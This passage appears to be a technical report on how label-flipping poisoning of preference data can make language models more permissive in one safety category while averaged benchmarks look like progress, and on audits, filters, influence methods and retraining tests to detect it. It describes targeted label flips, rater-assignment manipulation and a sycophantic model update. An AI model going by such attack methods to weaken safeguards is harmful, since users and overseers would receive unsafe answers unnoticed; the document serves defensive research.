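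Following a category from one release to the next is also difficult. OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one category for GPT-5.6, so harassment prompts now dilute any shift that affects only hate speech. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards because the policies, graders and prompts change. Each card includes new results for older models, but these come from the models' latest versions. If the same poisoned data had gone into an update of the older model, both sets of results would include the shift, and the comparison could show no difference.

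### When fewer refusals look like progress

Developers also test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to support a suicidal friend. A model that has become more willing to answer any request about suicide, harmful or not, will pass these tests more often.

Suppose a clean model refuses 98% of harmful requests about self-harm and answers 85% of harmless ones. After an attack, it refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 97% of the harmless ones. A score that averages the two rates rises from 91.5% to 93.5%, although the model now answers five times as many harmful requests. A developer trying to reduce over-refusal might take the higher score as a sign of success.

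Reporting the two rates separately avoids that mistake within a category, but averaging each rate across categories can still hide the shift. If self-harm is one of twenty equally weighted categories, the same attack lowers the overall refusal rate for harmful requests by 0.4 points and raises the overall answer rate for harmless ones by 0.6 points. Those changes look like a small, deliberate adjustment towards helpfulness. OpenAI plots GPT-6 Astra's safety on harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones and reports an improvement on both. This is better evidence than either measure alone, but a model can improve on both averages and still get worse in one category.

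In Anthropic's results without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rate of the five recent Claude models listed, at 0%, but also the lowest harmless rate on harmful requests. A model can do well on both measures, since Claude Mythos 5 had the highest harmless rate and refused only 0.03% of the harmless requests. When over-refusal is already this close to zero, an attack can barely reduce it, so an attack is more likely to be mistaken for an improvement in models that still refuse too much.

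### Changes that the tests did not measure

In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave an early demonstration that flipped preference labels could change a property that safety tests don't measure. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a public safety dataset. They flipped 5% of the preference labels to favour longer answers, choosing pairs to limit the damage to safety. Longer answers can cost users more because companies often charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. For comparison, they also flipped the same number of labels at random among pairs where the rejected answer was longer.

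| Preference labels | Average answer length | Reward model's accuracy on safety | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63 tokens | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| Selected flips | 86 tokens | 69.0% | 9.9% |
| Random flips | 74 tokens | 69.9% | 13.7% |

The share of harmful answers rose by a third, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the selected flips maintained good safety alignment is only roughly true. Yet a separate reward model trained on clean labels scored the poisoned policy's answers slightly higher on average than the clean policy's. In another experiment, the team flipped labels in favour of exclamation marks, which then appeared in 76% of answers, up from 2%.

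The random flips are more worrying for anyone who relies on a reward model's accuracy, because they barely changed its accuracy on safety but nearly doubled the number of harmful answers the policy gave. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate reward model did not necessarily produce a safer policy.

One version of the attack affected only questions beginning with "How". The reward model's accuracy on safety fell from 71% to 60% on these questions and stayed at about 70% on the rest. "How" questions appear to have made up less than a fifth of the test, so overall accuracy would have fallen by only about one and a half points. However, the policy's rate of harmful answers rose more on the other questions (from 8.5% to 14.3%), where the reward model had seemed unaffected, than on the "How" questions (from 1.9% to 2.6%). The policy therefore needs to be tested too, even when the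 reward model's results are broken down by category.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an accidental parallel. It combined a new reward signal based on users' ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The update had done well in offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

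That user trial judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model trained to please raters will tend to do well when similar raters judge it. Poisoned labels can create a similar weakness. If an attacker flips labels throughout a preference dataset before the developer sets aside some pairs for testing, the test set will contain flipped labels too, and a poisoned reward model may score better than a clean one.

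OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. By 2026, OpenAI was also publishing category scores for monthly updates to a single model.

A permissive shift in one category would probably take longer to notice than flattery did. Flattery appeared in ordinary conversations on all kinds of subjects, so a great many people saw it within two days. Far fewer people ask for help with self-harm or violence, and those who get the instructions they wanted have little reason to give the answer a thumbs-down.

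## Finding altered labels in the preference data

A developer can check preference data for tampering before training on it. Searching for harmful text doesn't help, because a dataset that teaches refusal has to contain harmful requests and harmful answers. Flipping a label also doesn't change the text, so keyword filters and duplicate checks give the same results before and after an attack. An AI auditor like those Dutta and colleagues tested could only look for chosen answers that seem worse than the rejected ones.

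One odd label is weak evidence of poisoning. Preference data typically has no true label, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, because annotators may legitimately prefer different answers. Annotators also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets that mix safety-related and ordinary questions, and found many cases in which one annotator gave clearly different scores for similar prompts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, argue that even screening by hand can't reliably identify poisoned pairs, since an odd label may reflect an honest but unusual preference. An unusually high share of odd labels in one category is much better evidence than any single label, so an audit should measure that share.

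### Relabelling a sample from each category

The most direct check is to have trusted raters relabel a random sample of pairs without seeing the original labels. The developer should sample each category separately, because a sample of the whole dataset would contain few pairs from a small category. If the developer sorts pairs into categories by prompt, flipped labels won't affect the sorting, because flipping a label doesn't change the prompt.

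Suppose that two honest raters disagree on a share d of the pairs in a category, and that an attacker flips a share f of the labels at random. The original and new labels then disagree on a share

d(1 − f) + (1 − d)f = d + f(1 − 2d)

Labels the attacker left alone disagree with the new labels as often as before, but a flipped label disagrees whenever the honest label would have agreed. If the original and new labels normally disagree 25% of the time and the attacker flips a quarter of the original labels, disagreement rises to 37.5%.

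By the sample-size formula from the previous section, the trusted raters need to judge about 215 pairs from the suspect category and another 215 from a comparison group to detect this rise with 80% power at 5% significance. The table gives the numbers for other flip rates, and for a category in which honest raters disagree only 5% of the time.

| Category flip rate | Disagreement (normally 25%) | Pairs per group | Disagreement (normally 5%) | Pairs per group |
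|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1,250 | 14% | 165 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 215 | 27.5% | 41 |
| 50% | 50% | 58 | 50% | 15 |

Flips are much easier to detect where honest raters agree, so clear labelling instructions help an audit as well as the training. In a contentious category, a flip rate of 10% may be practically undetectable. If the category contains only 2,000 pairs, a sample of 1,250 is more than half of it.

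A developer who already knows the normal rate of disagreement does not need a comparison group of equal size. In the example, about 100 pairs are enough to detect a rise from 25% to 37.5% in one category. Checking twenty categories, with the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, takes about 190 pairs in each, or 3,800 in total.

The normal rate of disagreement differs between categories. Raters may agree readily that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to build a bomb but disagree about the best reply to somebody who mentions self-harm. Comparing rates across categories would then make the self-harm labels look suspicious even if nobody had altered them. One remedy is to have two trusted raters judge each sampled pair independently. Their disagreement with each other estimates the normal rate for that category, and the original labels, if unaltered, should disagree with theirs about as often.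 Even unaltered labels can be expected to disagree somewhat more, because a small team that has trained together will probably agree more than a large outside workforce does.

The direction of disagreements between the original labels and a trusted rater's labels can also help detect tampering. Suppose two honest raters both favour the safe answer on 70% of pairs, both favour the harmful one on 5%, and disagree on the remaining 25%. If they follow the same standard, their disagreements should divide evenly, with 12.5% of pairs in each direction. An attacker then flips a quarter of all the original labels, choosing only from those that favour the safe answer. The share of pairs where the original label favours the harmful answer and the trusted rater favours the safe one rises from 12.5% to about 34%, while the share with the opposite pattern falls to about 9%. Carelessness or fatigue would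 normally add disagreements in both directions, but lenient annotators would also produce a lopsided pattern, so the imbalance alone doesn't establish that someone tampered with the labels.

The dates of the labels can help narrow down the cause of a change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift (labels changing over time) among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Gradual change across all categories looks like drift. A sudden rise in one category, starting with one delivery of data, suggests new instructions, a new group of annotators or tampering, and the developer can check which of these happened. The trusted raters should judge old and new pairs in mixed order, because otherwise drift in their own standards could look like a change in the data.

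### Checking annotators within each category

An annotator who is reliable overall can still be unreliable on one subject. Suppose someone labels 1,000 pairs, 20 of them about self-harm, and reverses all 20 of those labels. If annotators normally disagree with the trusted raters on 25% of pairs, this annotator's overall rate rises only to 26%. But on the 20 self-harm pairs, disagreements rise from about 5 to about 15, which would happen by chance about four times in a million.

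With 500 annotators and twenty categories, a developer would have 10,000 combinations to check. Honest labels would rarely produce even one result as extreme as that of a saboteur who reverses everything, so the audit would identify that person. A saboteur who reverses half of the self-harm labels would disagree on about 10 of the 20 pairs. Honest annotators reach 10 or more disagreements 1.4% of the time, so about 140 of the 10,000 combinations would do so by chance. Relabelling 20 pairs for every combination would also take 200,000 judgements. A developer would do better to start with the category samples and examine individual annotators only where those samples look suspicious.

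When several people have judged the same items, statistical models can estimate annotators' reliability from the existing labels. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) warns that a single overall score can make a specialist look unreliable even if their labels are sound within their own field. Its model therefore estimates each annotator's reliability item by item, together with the correct labels. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes one model that estimates each annotator's expertise on each topic, and another in which a strongly negative expertise score represents someone who gives wrong answers on purpose. These models assume that a correct label exists, so they suit clear violations of a safety policy better than matters of taste.

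Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, came close to testing whether labels alone can reveal a bias about one subject. They had GPT-4o label answers as safe or unsafe, once with an added rule to treat weapons content as safe and once with a rule to treat drug content as safe. They then recorded which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, each text contained, and fitted a simple model to predict each annotator's labels from those concepts.

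The fitted models revealed the difference between the annotators. The model for the annotator that tolerated weapons relied on drug concepts to predict "unsafe", and the model for the annotator that tolerated drugs relied on weapon concepts. This is encouraging, but both annotators exempted a whole subject by rule and judged single answers rather than pairs. Someone who reversed only some of the labels on a subject would leave a weaker pattern.

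An unusual pattern doesn't establish sabotage either. Oesterling and colleagues used five language models as annotators, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of answers about drugs and weapons. The team also studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others thought it was unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing, and the policy was unclear on this point. These raters were stricter than the safety experts, but similar misunderstandings could make someone more lenient.

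Checks on annotators can also miss manipulation by whoever assigns the work. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, simulated an organiser who uses raters' past judgements to decide who rates which item. The raters answer honestly, and the organiser does not change anyone's workload, the number of ratings per item or any demographic quotas. The size of the effect depended heavily on the data. In one split of a chatbot safety dataset, steering assignments towards strict raters increased the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 15.6% to 72.4%, but in another split the share rose only from 0% to 5.0%.

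To make a model more permissive about self-harm, an organiser could give most self-harm pairs to the annotators who are most lenient about the subject. Liu and colleagues tested the equivalent on ratings of hazards in road videos, steering the ratings in both directions. The share of videos that the model flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points in one direction and fell by 9.5 in the other. In the self-harm case, the annotators' labels would match their own past behaviour, so an annotator check would find nothing new. Relabelling might show excess disagreement in the category, but the developer could easily blame the annotators. To find the actual cause, auditors have to compare the assignments with what a random draw would have produced.

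### Comparing each pair with its neighbours

Relabelling covers only a sample. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, developed a way to search an entire dataset for labels that conflict with those of similar pairs. It works in five steps:

1. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search finds the 15 most similar prompts.
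2. A second language model reads the prompt and both answers in random order. The software records the probability that this model gives to the human annotator's choice.
3. The model reads the same pair again, this time after seeing one neighbour and its label as an example. The software repeats this for all 15 neighbours.
4. The software averages the changes in the logarithm of the probability and compares the average with those of the neighbours.
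5. The pairs with the most extreme results go to an arbitrator, a more capable language model. It sees each flagged pair next to the neighbour that conflicts with it most, and decides whether either label is clearly wrong.

For a pair i and a neighbour j, the change in the third step is

log P(label of i | pair i, neighbour j with its label) − log P(label of i | pair i)

A strongly negative average means the neighbours' labels make this one less plausible. A strongly positive average is also suspicious, because it tends to occur when the label looks so implausible by itself that almost any example raises its probability.

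Song and colleagues applied the method to all 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset and flagged 8,500 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as the arbitrator, found a contradiction in 41% of the flagged cases and identified 3,873 pairs with flawed labels. The errors included unhelpful evasions, invented facts, and pairs in which the annotator had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. The arbitrator faulted the flagged pair itself in 32.4% of cases, 2.2 times the 14.9% rate for randomly chosen pairs put through the same procedure.

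The search found many errors that would have been hard to find otherwise, including 968 whose labels looked ordinary until the model was shown their neighbours. Filters that score each pair alone missed more than 99% of these 968. The search needed only about ten hours on one graphics processor and 8,500 calls to the arbitrator, rather than one call for every pair.

The audit was far from complete, however. The arbitrator faulted 14.9% of pairs in the random sample. If that rate holds across the dataset, about 24,000 labels are flawed, and the audit found about a sixth of them. An attacker who flipped 1,000 labels would add only about 4% to that total, so ordinary errors could hide the attack. To detect the flipped labels, the developer would need to count confirmed errors by category, then have people relabel a random sample from any category with an unusual number.

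The arbitrator's verdicts need checking too. In the dataset's evaluation split, Song and colleagues flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and Gemini confirmed 191 of them as errors. In one, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is all right to drive, and the annotator had chosen an answer that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that recommends a bus or an Uber. When the researchers gave the flagged pairs to two more language models, from Meta and Anthropic, all three models reached the same verdict on only 48% of them. At least two of the three confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The models disagreed mainly because they differed in how strict they were about calling a label wrong.

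Errors in the evaluation data matter because they penalise a model for preferring the better answer. Three models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all evaluation pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the 191 pairs that Gemini confirmed as errors. The researchers acknowledge that some of this could reflect preferences that language models share.

Correcting the training data slightly increased the share of evaluation pairs that the model ranked correctly, from 68.5% to 69.0%. On 142 pairs whose evaluation labels the researchers had reversed, the best of the cleaned versions scored 72.5%, up from 69.0%. The errors in the training data were natural and scattered, so the results don't show how much the same cleaning would undo a concentrated attack.

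### When most labels in a category are flipped

The neighbour method depends on most of the neighbours having correct labels. Song and colleagues looked for natural errors, not a planted attack, so what follows is an inference from how the score works. At a category flip rate of 25%, about 4 of a typical pair's 15 neighbours would have flipped labels, and a flipped label would still stand out against the correct majority. At 80%, about 12 of the 15 would be flipped, so flipped labels would match most of their neighbours and the remaining correct labels would stand out instead.

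The language model's own ratings offer only limited protection because the score measures how far a pair stands out from its neighbours. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may rate every flipped label in the category as implausible, but if the labels are all equally implausible, none will stand out.

Given a correctly labelled pair and a flipped neighbour, the arbitrator might still identify the neighbour as the mislabelled one. It found only the neighbour mislabelled in about a fifth of the contradictions it confirmed in Anthropic's data. A long run of such verdicts in one category would be a warning sign. In one of their retraining runs, Song and colleagues deleted nearly all the flagged pairs without arbitration, which worked almost as well as arbitration on ordinary errors. In a category where most labels are flipped, the same rule would tend to delete the correctly labelled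 pairs, which could make the poisoning worse.

Statistical models that infer the correct label from what most annotators say are vulnerable in the same way, and could classify the honest minority as malicious. Relabelling by trusted raters avoids this problem because their judgments come from outside the dataset. In a category where trusted raters would normally disagree with 25% of the labels, flipping 80% of them would raise disagreement to 65%, which even a small sample would reveal.

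### Tests of automatic filters

Many developers already filter preference data to remove ordinary mistakes. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets. In the main experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The method that scored highest on all four datasets used a committee of six publicly available reward models and deleted every pair on which most of them disagreed with the label.

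Reversing the suspect labels usually gave worse results than deleting the pairs. On a safety dataset, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 when the researchers deleted the pairs the committee rejected, and 3.2 when they reversed the labels. Yeh and Li explain that some of the rejected labels were correct, and that reversing a label can't repair a pair with a vague prompt or two bad answers. Reversal did no such damage when Song and colleagues retrained with it, reversing only labels that the arbitrator had examined and found to be backwards.

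A committee trained on other data has an advantage against poisoning because flipped labels in the suspect dataset can't have influenced it. Some other methods train reward models on the suspect dataset itself and look for labels to which these models assign low probability. If most labels in a category are flipped, these models will learn the flipped preference and assign low probability to the unaltered labels instead.

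Yeh and Li didn't have known correct labels, so they couldn't measure how many bad labels each cleaning method caught or how many good ones it discarded. They could judge the methods only by the resulting models. Researchers who poison the data themselves know which pairs are bad, and their results are less encouraging.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues flipped 0.3% of the labels in safety data for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so that the model would overrate or underrate one particular answer. They then tested three defences. One removed pairs whose text was a statistical outlier. Another trained the model once, removed the pairs it fitted worst and trained it again. The third, called ALIBI, added random noise to the labels and corrected for the noise statistically. None of them made a significant difference, and the attack still succeeded nearly every time.

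The filter for badly fitted pairs failed even though the researchers set it to remove one and a half times as many pairs as they had altered. A real defender wouldn't know how many pairs had been altered. ALIBI did better on product recommendations, where it cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 100% to about 60% for promoting a product and about 40% for demoting one. The language-model result comes from one run with one target answer, so it doesn't establish how well the filters would work against flips spread over a whole category.

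Filtering by loss has worked somewhat better on natural errors. When Song and colleagues trained a model with DPO on Anthropic's data, it failed to learn the pairs that the arbitrator had faulted. Partway through training, a randomly chosen faulty pair had a higher loss than a randomly chosen sound one about 71% of the time, while the neighbour score ranked them correctly about 66% of the time. However, the developer can measure the loss only after starting to train on the suspect data. The results probably differ from those for the planted flips because natural errors conflict with the rest of the data. Flips that all serve one aim reinforce each other, so a model can fit them well, which keeps their loss low.

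The most detailed detection rates come from image generation. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data with an attack called BadReward, which makes tiny changes to images without changing the labels. They tested six statistical detectors, and each caught less than 7% of the poisoned pairs when set to wrongly flag 1% of clean ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best detector caught 23.8%, though part of its success may have come from differences between the programs that made the poisoned and clean images.

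These rates make a filter hard to use. If 2% of the pairs in a dataset of 100,000 were poisoned, the best detector at the looser threshold would flag about 480 of the 2,000 poisoned pairs, along with about 4,900 clean ones. Human annotators did no better when three of them inspected each of 120 poisoned pairs, as their combined verdict flagged only one.

The figures don't transfer directly to label flips, because Duan and colleagues altered the images so that honest annotators would choose the one the attacker wanted. When people relabelled the poisoned pairs, they confirmed the intended label 92% of the time. Relabelling is the most dependable check for flipped labels, but it would have missed nearly all of this poisoned data. It is also less reliable when there are only a few flips in a category where honest raters often disagree. A developer may then have to limit the effect of the flips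 during training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a way to do this without identifying the altered pairs.

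## Testing trained models for a shift in one category

A label audit can miss an attack, so developers also need to test the models trained on the labels. They can compare reward margins, then compare the tuned models' answers, and finally retrain without the suspect labels. Margins are the quickest to check, but only retraining tests whether the labels made the model more permissive.

### Reward margins on trusted pairs

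A margin test requires a fixed set of preference pairs in each category, labeled by trusted raters and kept out of the training data. The suspect reward model and a trusted earlier one both score these pairs.

Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that trusted raters preferred the safe answer in 100 self-harm pairs, and that the earlier model agrees with them on 75 and the suspect model on 60. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of 100 pairs, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But suppose both models were tested on the same pairs and disagree on only 25, with the earlier model right on 20 of those. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

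The size of the margins also matters, because a preference can weaken a lot before it reverses. Separately trained reward models can have different scales, so the developer should compare the change in each category with the change in the others. If the average self-harm margin falls from 3.0 to 1.2 while the margins in other categories fall from 3.0 to 2.4, a change of scale may explain the drop to 2.4 in every category, but the further drop to 1.2 on self-harm needs another explanation.

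DPO produces no separate reward model, but the tuned policy implies a margin for each pair:

β log [π(safe) / π_ref(safe)] − β log [π(harmful) / π_ref(harmful)]

This is the quantity inside the DPO loss, computed on a trusted pair. We can compare two policies on this measure if they started from the same reference model.

Normal margins don't clear the policy, as the random flips tested by Wang and colleagues showed.

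### Safety features inside a reward model

A margin doesn't show which properties of an answer the reward model responds to. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for these properties with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes another model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal.

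They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. The autoencoder read the activations three-quarters of the way through the network. Its dictionary had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. For each feature i, they added up its activation over all the chosen answers (hᵢ⁺) and all the rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and calculated

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

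A score near zero means the feature is about equally active on both sides. C is the average total activation of a feature, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read examples of the features with the largest positive or negative scores and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. 32 features received the top rating. In a check on 500 random features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

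The feature descriptions are less reliable than the scores. GPT-4o described the top feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its score of 0.59 means it was more active in the chosen answers, which were mostly the safer ones. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains the danger.

Shi and colleagues also tested how flipped labels affect a reward model. The table gives scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a public test for reward models.

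| Labels | Safety (1B) | Chat (1B) | Safety (3B) | Chat (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% flipped at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% flipped, aimed at safety | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The targeted flips lowered safety by about 20 points, while the chat score rose slightly. As a defense, removing the 4% of pairs ranked lowest for safety by these features raised the safety scores to 94.2 and 96.5. These gains of less than 2 points are modest, since random flips alone moved the scores by up to a point in either direction.

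The results give only an overall safety score, so they don't show whether the method can isolate a single category. A developer could run trusted self-harm pairs through both reward models and check which features still separate safe answers from harmful ones. This could miss an attack, because the autoencoder takes its input from before the network's final layers. In the earlier two-feature example, flipped labels reversed the weight on a feature without changing the feature itself. The same could happen here, and the change would then show up in the margins but not in the features.

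Bhalla and colleagues used similar features to predict what a policy would learn from a preference dataset. One version of their method groups prompts by subject and identifies features that are more common in each group's chosen answers than elsewhere. It can therefore distinguish data that reward refusing unsafe requests from data that reward refusing harmless ones. A category test needs predictions for individual groups of prompts, but these explained only 58% of the variation in how the policy changed, compared with 90% for a version that started from features of the answers.

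### Compliance rates and harmless look-alikes

Comparing compliance rates gives stronger evidence because it measures what users would receive. Both models respond to the same harmful requests in each category, and the same grader judges the responses without knowing which model wrote them. The models also respond to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, like those used to test for over-refusal.

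The two results together show whether a model has become worse at telling the requests apart or simply more willing to answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures the first of these as

separation = z(share of harmless requests answered) − z(share of harmful requests answered)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The table starts from the clean model in the earlier example on over-refusal.

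| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 85% | 3.1 |
| Fewer needless refusals | 2% | 97% | 3.9 |
| More willing to answer anything | 10% | 97% | 3.2 |
| Lost safeguards only | 10% | 85% | 2.3 |

The third model separates harmful requests from harmless ones as well as the clean model does, even though it answers more of the harmful ones. Separation can therefore help a developer interpret a rise in compliance, but good separation should never be a reason to accept the rise. A model that answers more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones would be especially suspicious, because lenient annotators are unlikely to cause both changes, but a fault that reversed every label on a subject could.

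Comparing checkpoints from before and after preference tuning isolates the effect of that stage, whereas differences between two releases may come from any change to the data or settings. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, made this comparison on OLMo 2, a model family whose developers release their data and intermediate checkpoints. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model complied far more often with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Both checkpoints refused the requests without the instruction, so a test made up of plain requests would have missed the change.

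A category test needs requests in several forms, including fiction, role play and detailed instructions about style, because the wording of a request can affect whether a shift appears. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the work by Bhalla and colleagues, the training pairs that weakened refusals often presented the harmful request as fiction. Flattery changed little overall, but it increased in response to nonsensical questions about physics.

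A shift that appears only after preference tuning points to that stage, but developers should check the earlier ones too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, at several checkpoints of open models. Most of it was present before preference tuning, which often had little or no further effect. But in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that how often OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. The two studies used different tests of sycophancy, and neither measured refusals. The stage responsible may also differ between pipelines.

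### Tracing the shift to training pairs

If compliance has risen, the developer can look for the pairs most likely to be responsible. Influence functions estimate how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more. For preference pair i, the formula is

influence of i = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair i, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a set of trusted pairs. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A positive result means that more weight on pair i would raise the loss on the trusted pairs. An investigation of a shift on self-harm would use self-harm pairs as the trusted set.

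In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to detect flipped labels in the training data of reward models with 8 billion parameters. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other statistical detectors scored about 60% on the same measure, and GPT-4o caught fewer flips than influence scores did at the same rate of false alarms.

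As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from another dataset, the figure fell to 62%. The method also found natural errors. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 original pairs that looked most harmful to the trusted set to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

These rates are good enough for choosing which pairs to inspect, but too low to establish that a particular pair is mislabelled, since reviewers considered 38 of the 100 top-ranked labels correct and 15 a tie. Influence scores may still work when an attacker has flipped most of the labels in a category, because the trusted pairs come from outside the suspect data. Comparing pairs with their neighbours fails in that case. Min and colleagues didn't test it, and their flips changed length and flattery rather than refusals.

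Goodfire used a cheaper method, which starts with prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. The average difference between the activations for the two responses represents the change in behaviour as a direction. Goodfire then calculated the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. Ranking 378,000 pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for having a language model read every pair. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple methods of this type approximate a form of influence estimate.

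A ranking of training steps by their influence on a behaviour can look convincing and still be wrong. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a known behaviour, a nonsense reply to a nonsense word, and then tried to trace it. Several estimators picked out the responsible training steps more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. The estimators had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything at all. The experiment used GRPO instead of preference pairs, but the same control would be worth including in any search for flipped labels.

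### Retraining without the suspect labels

A developer can directly test whether the suspect labels caused the shift by returning to the checkpoint from before preference tuning, changing only those labels and training again. Continuing to train the finished model on corrected labels would not test this, because it could restore refusals whatever had weakened them.

Goodfire retrained OLMo 2 in this way. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%. It did not increase over-refusal, as measured by XSTest, or lower scores in mathematics and instruction following. Swapping the labels on the same pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered the mathematics score. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Flipped labels would produce the same pattern.

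The retraining shows that these pairs contributed to the shift. Goodfire also took the success of swapping as a sign that many of the labels were wrong, but it is weaker evidence of that. Removing any labels that favour harmful answers makes a model stricter, even if annotators chose those labels honestly. The table shows this for 200 pairs in a category where 75% of honest labels favour the safe answer. It gives the fitted reward margins before and after an attacker flips a quarter of the labels at random.

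| Change before retraining | Margin, honest labels | Margin, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Remove 20 random pairs | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Remove 20 pairs that favour the harmful answer | 1.61 | 0.82 |
| Swap the labels on those 20 pairs | 1.73 | 0.97 |
| Replace every label with a trusted rater's | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Removal and swapping raise the margin in both columns. Replacing every label with one from trusted raters is more informative, because it restores the poisoned category and leaves the honest one unchanged. This may be affordable for a small category, such as the 2,000 self-harm pairs in the earlier example. The trusted raters must follow the same labelling policy as the original annotators, or the retrained model will also reflect the difference in policy.

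Tests that delete suspect training examples need a control that deletes the same number at random. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviours from a model by deleting the supervised training examples that seemed responsible. Deleting the top 10% or 25% rarely worked better than random deletion. For instance, the model kept telling users that their feelings were valid, although fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase.

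Unlike the other behaviours, refusal declined when researchers removed the training examples linked to it. It did not appear when they trained the model only on coding problems, but it returned when they added the removed examples to the coding data. This suggests that refusals depend on identifiable examples, which makes retraining more promising for a permissive shift than for many other behaviours. The experiment used supervised training, so it doesn't show how refusals learned from preference pairs would respond.

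If removing suspect pairs doesn't remove the shift, the data may still be the cause. Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's method to choose and remove up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs behind OLMo 3's sycophancy, and the sycophancy remained. Yet the labels clearly mattered. Training on a large subset in which one model had written every chosen answer and a smaller model every rejected one produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when all the labels were reversed. The model that wrote the chosen answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and traces of this difference were spread over the whole subset, though hardly any pair contained open sycophancy. Flipped labels in one category should be easier to find and remove because they share a subject. But if a lenient model wrote most of the chosen answers, its leniency might be spread through the data in the same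 way.

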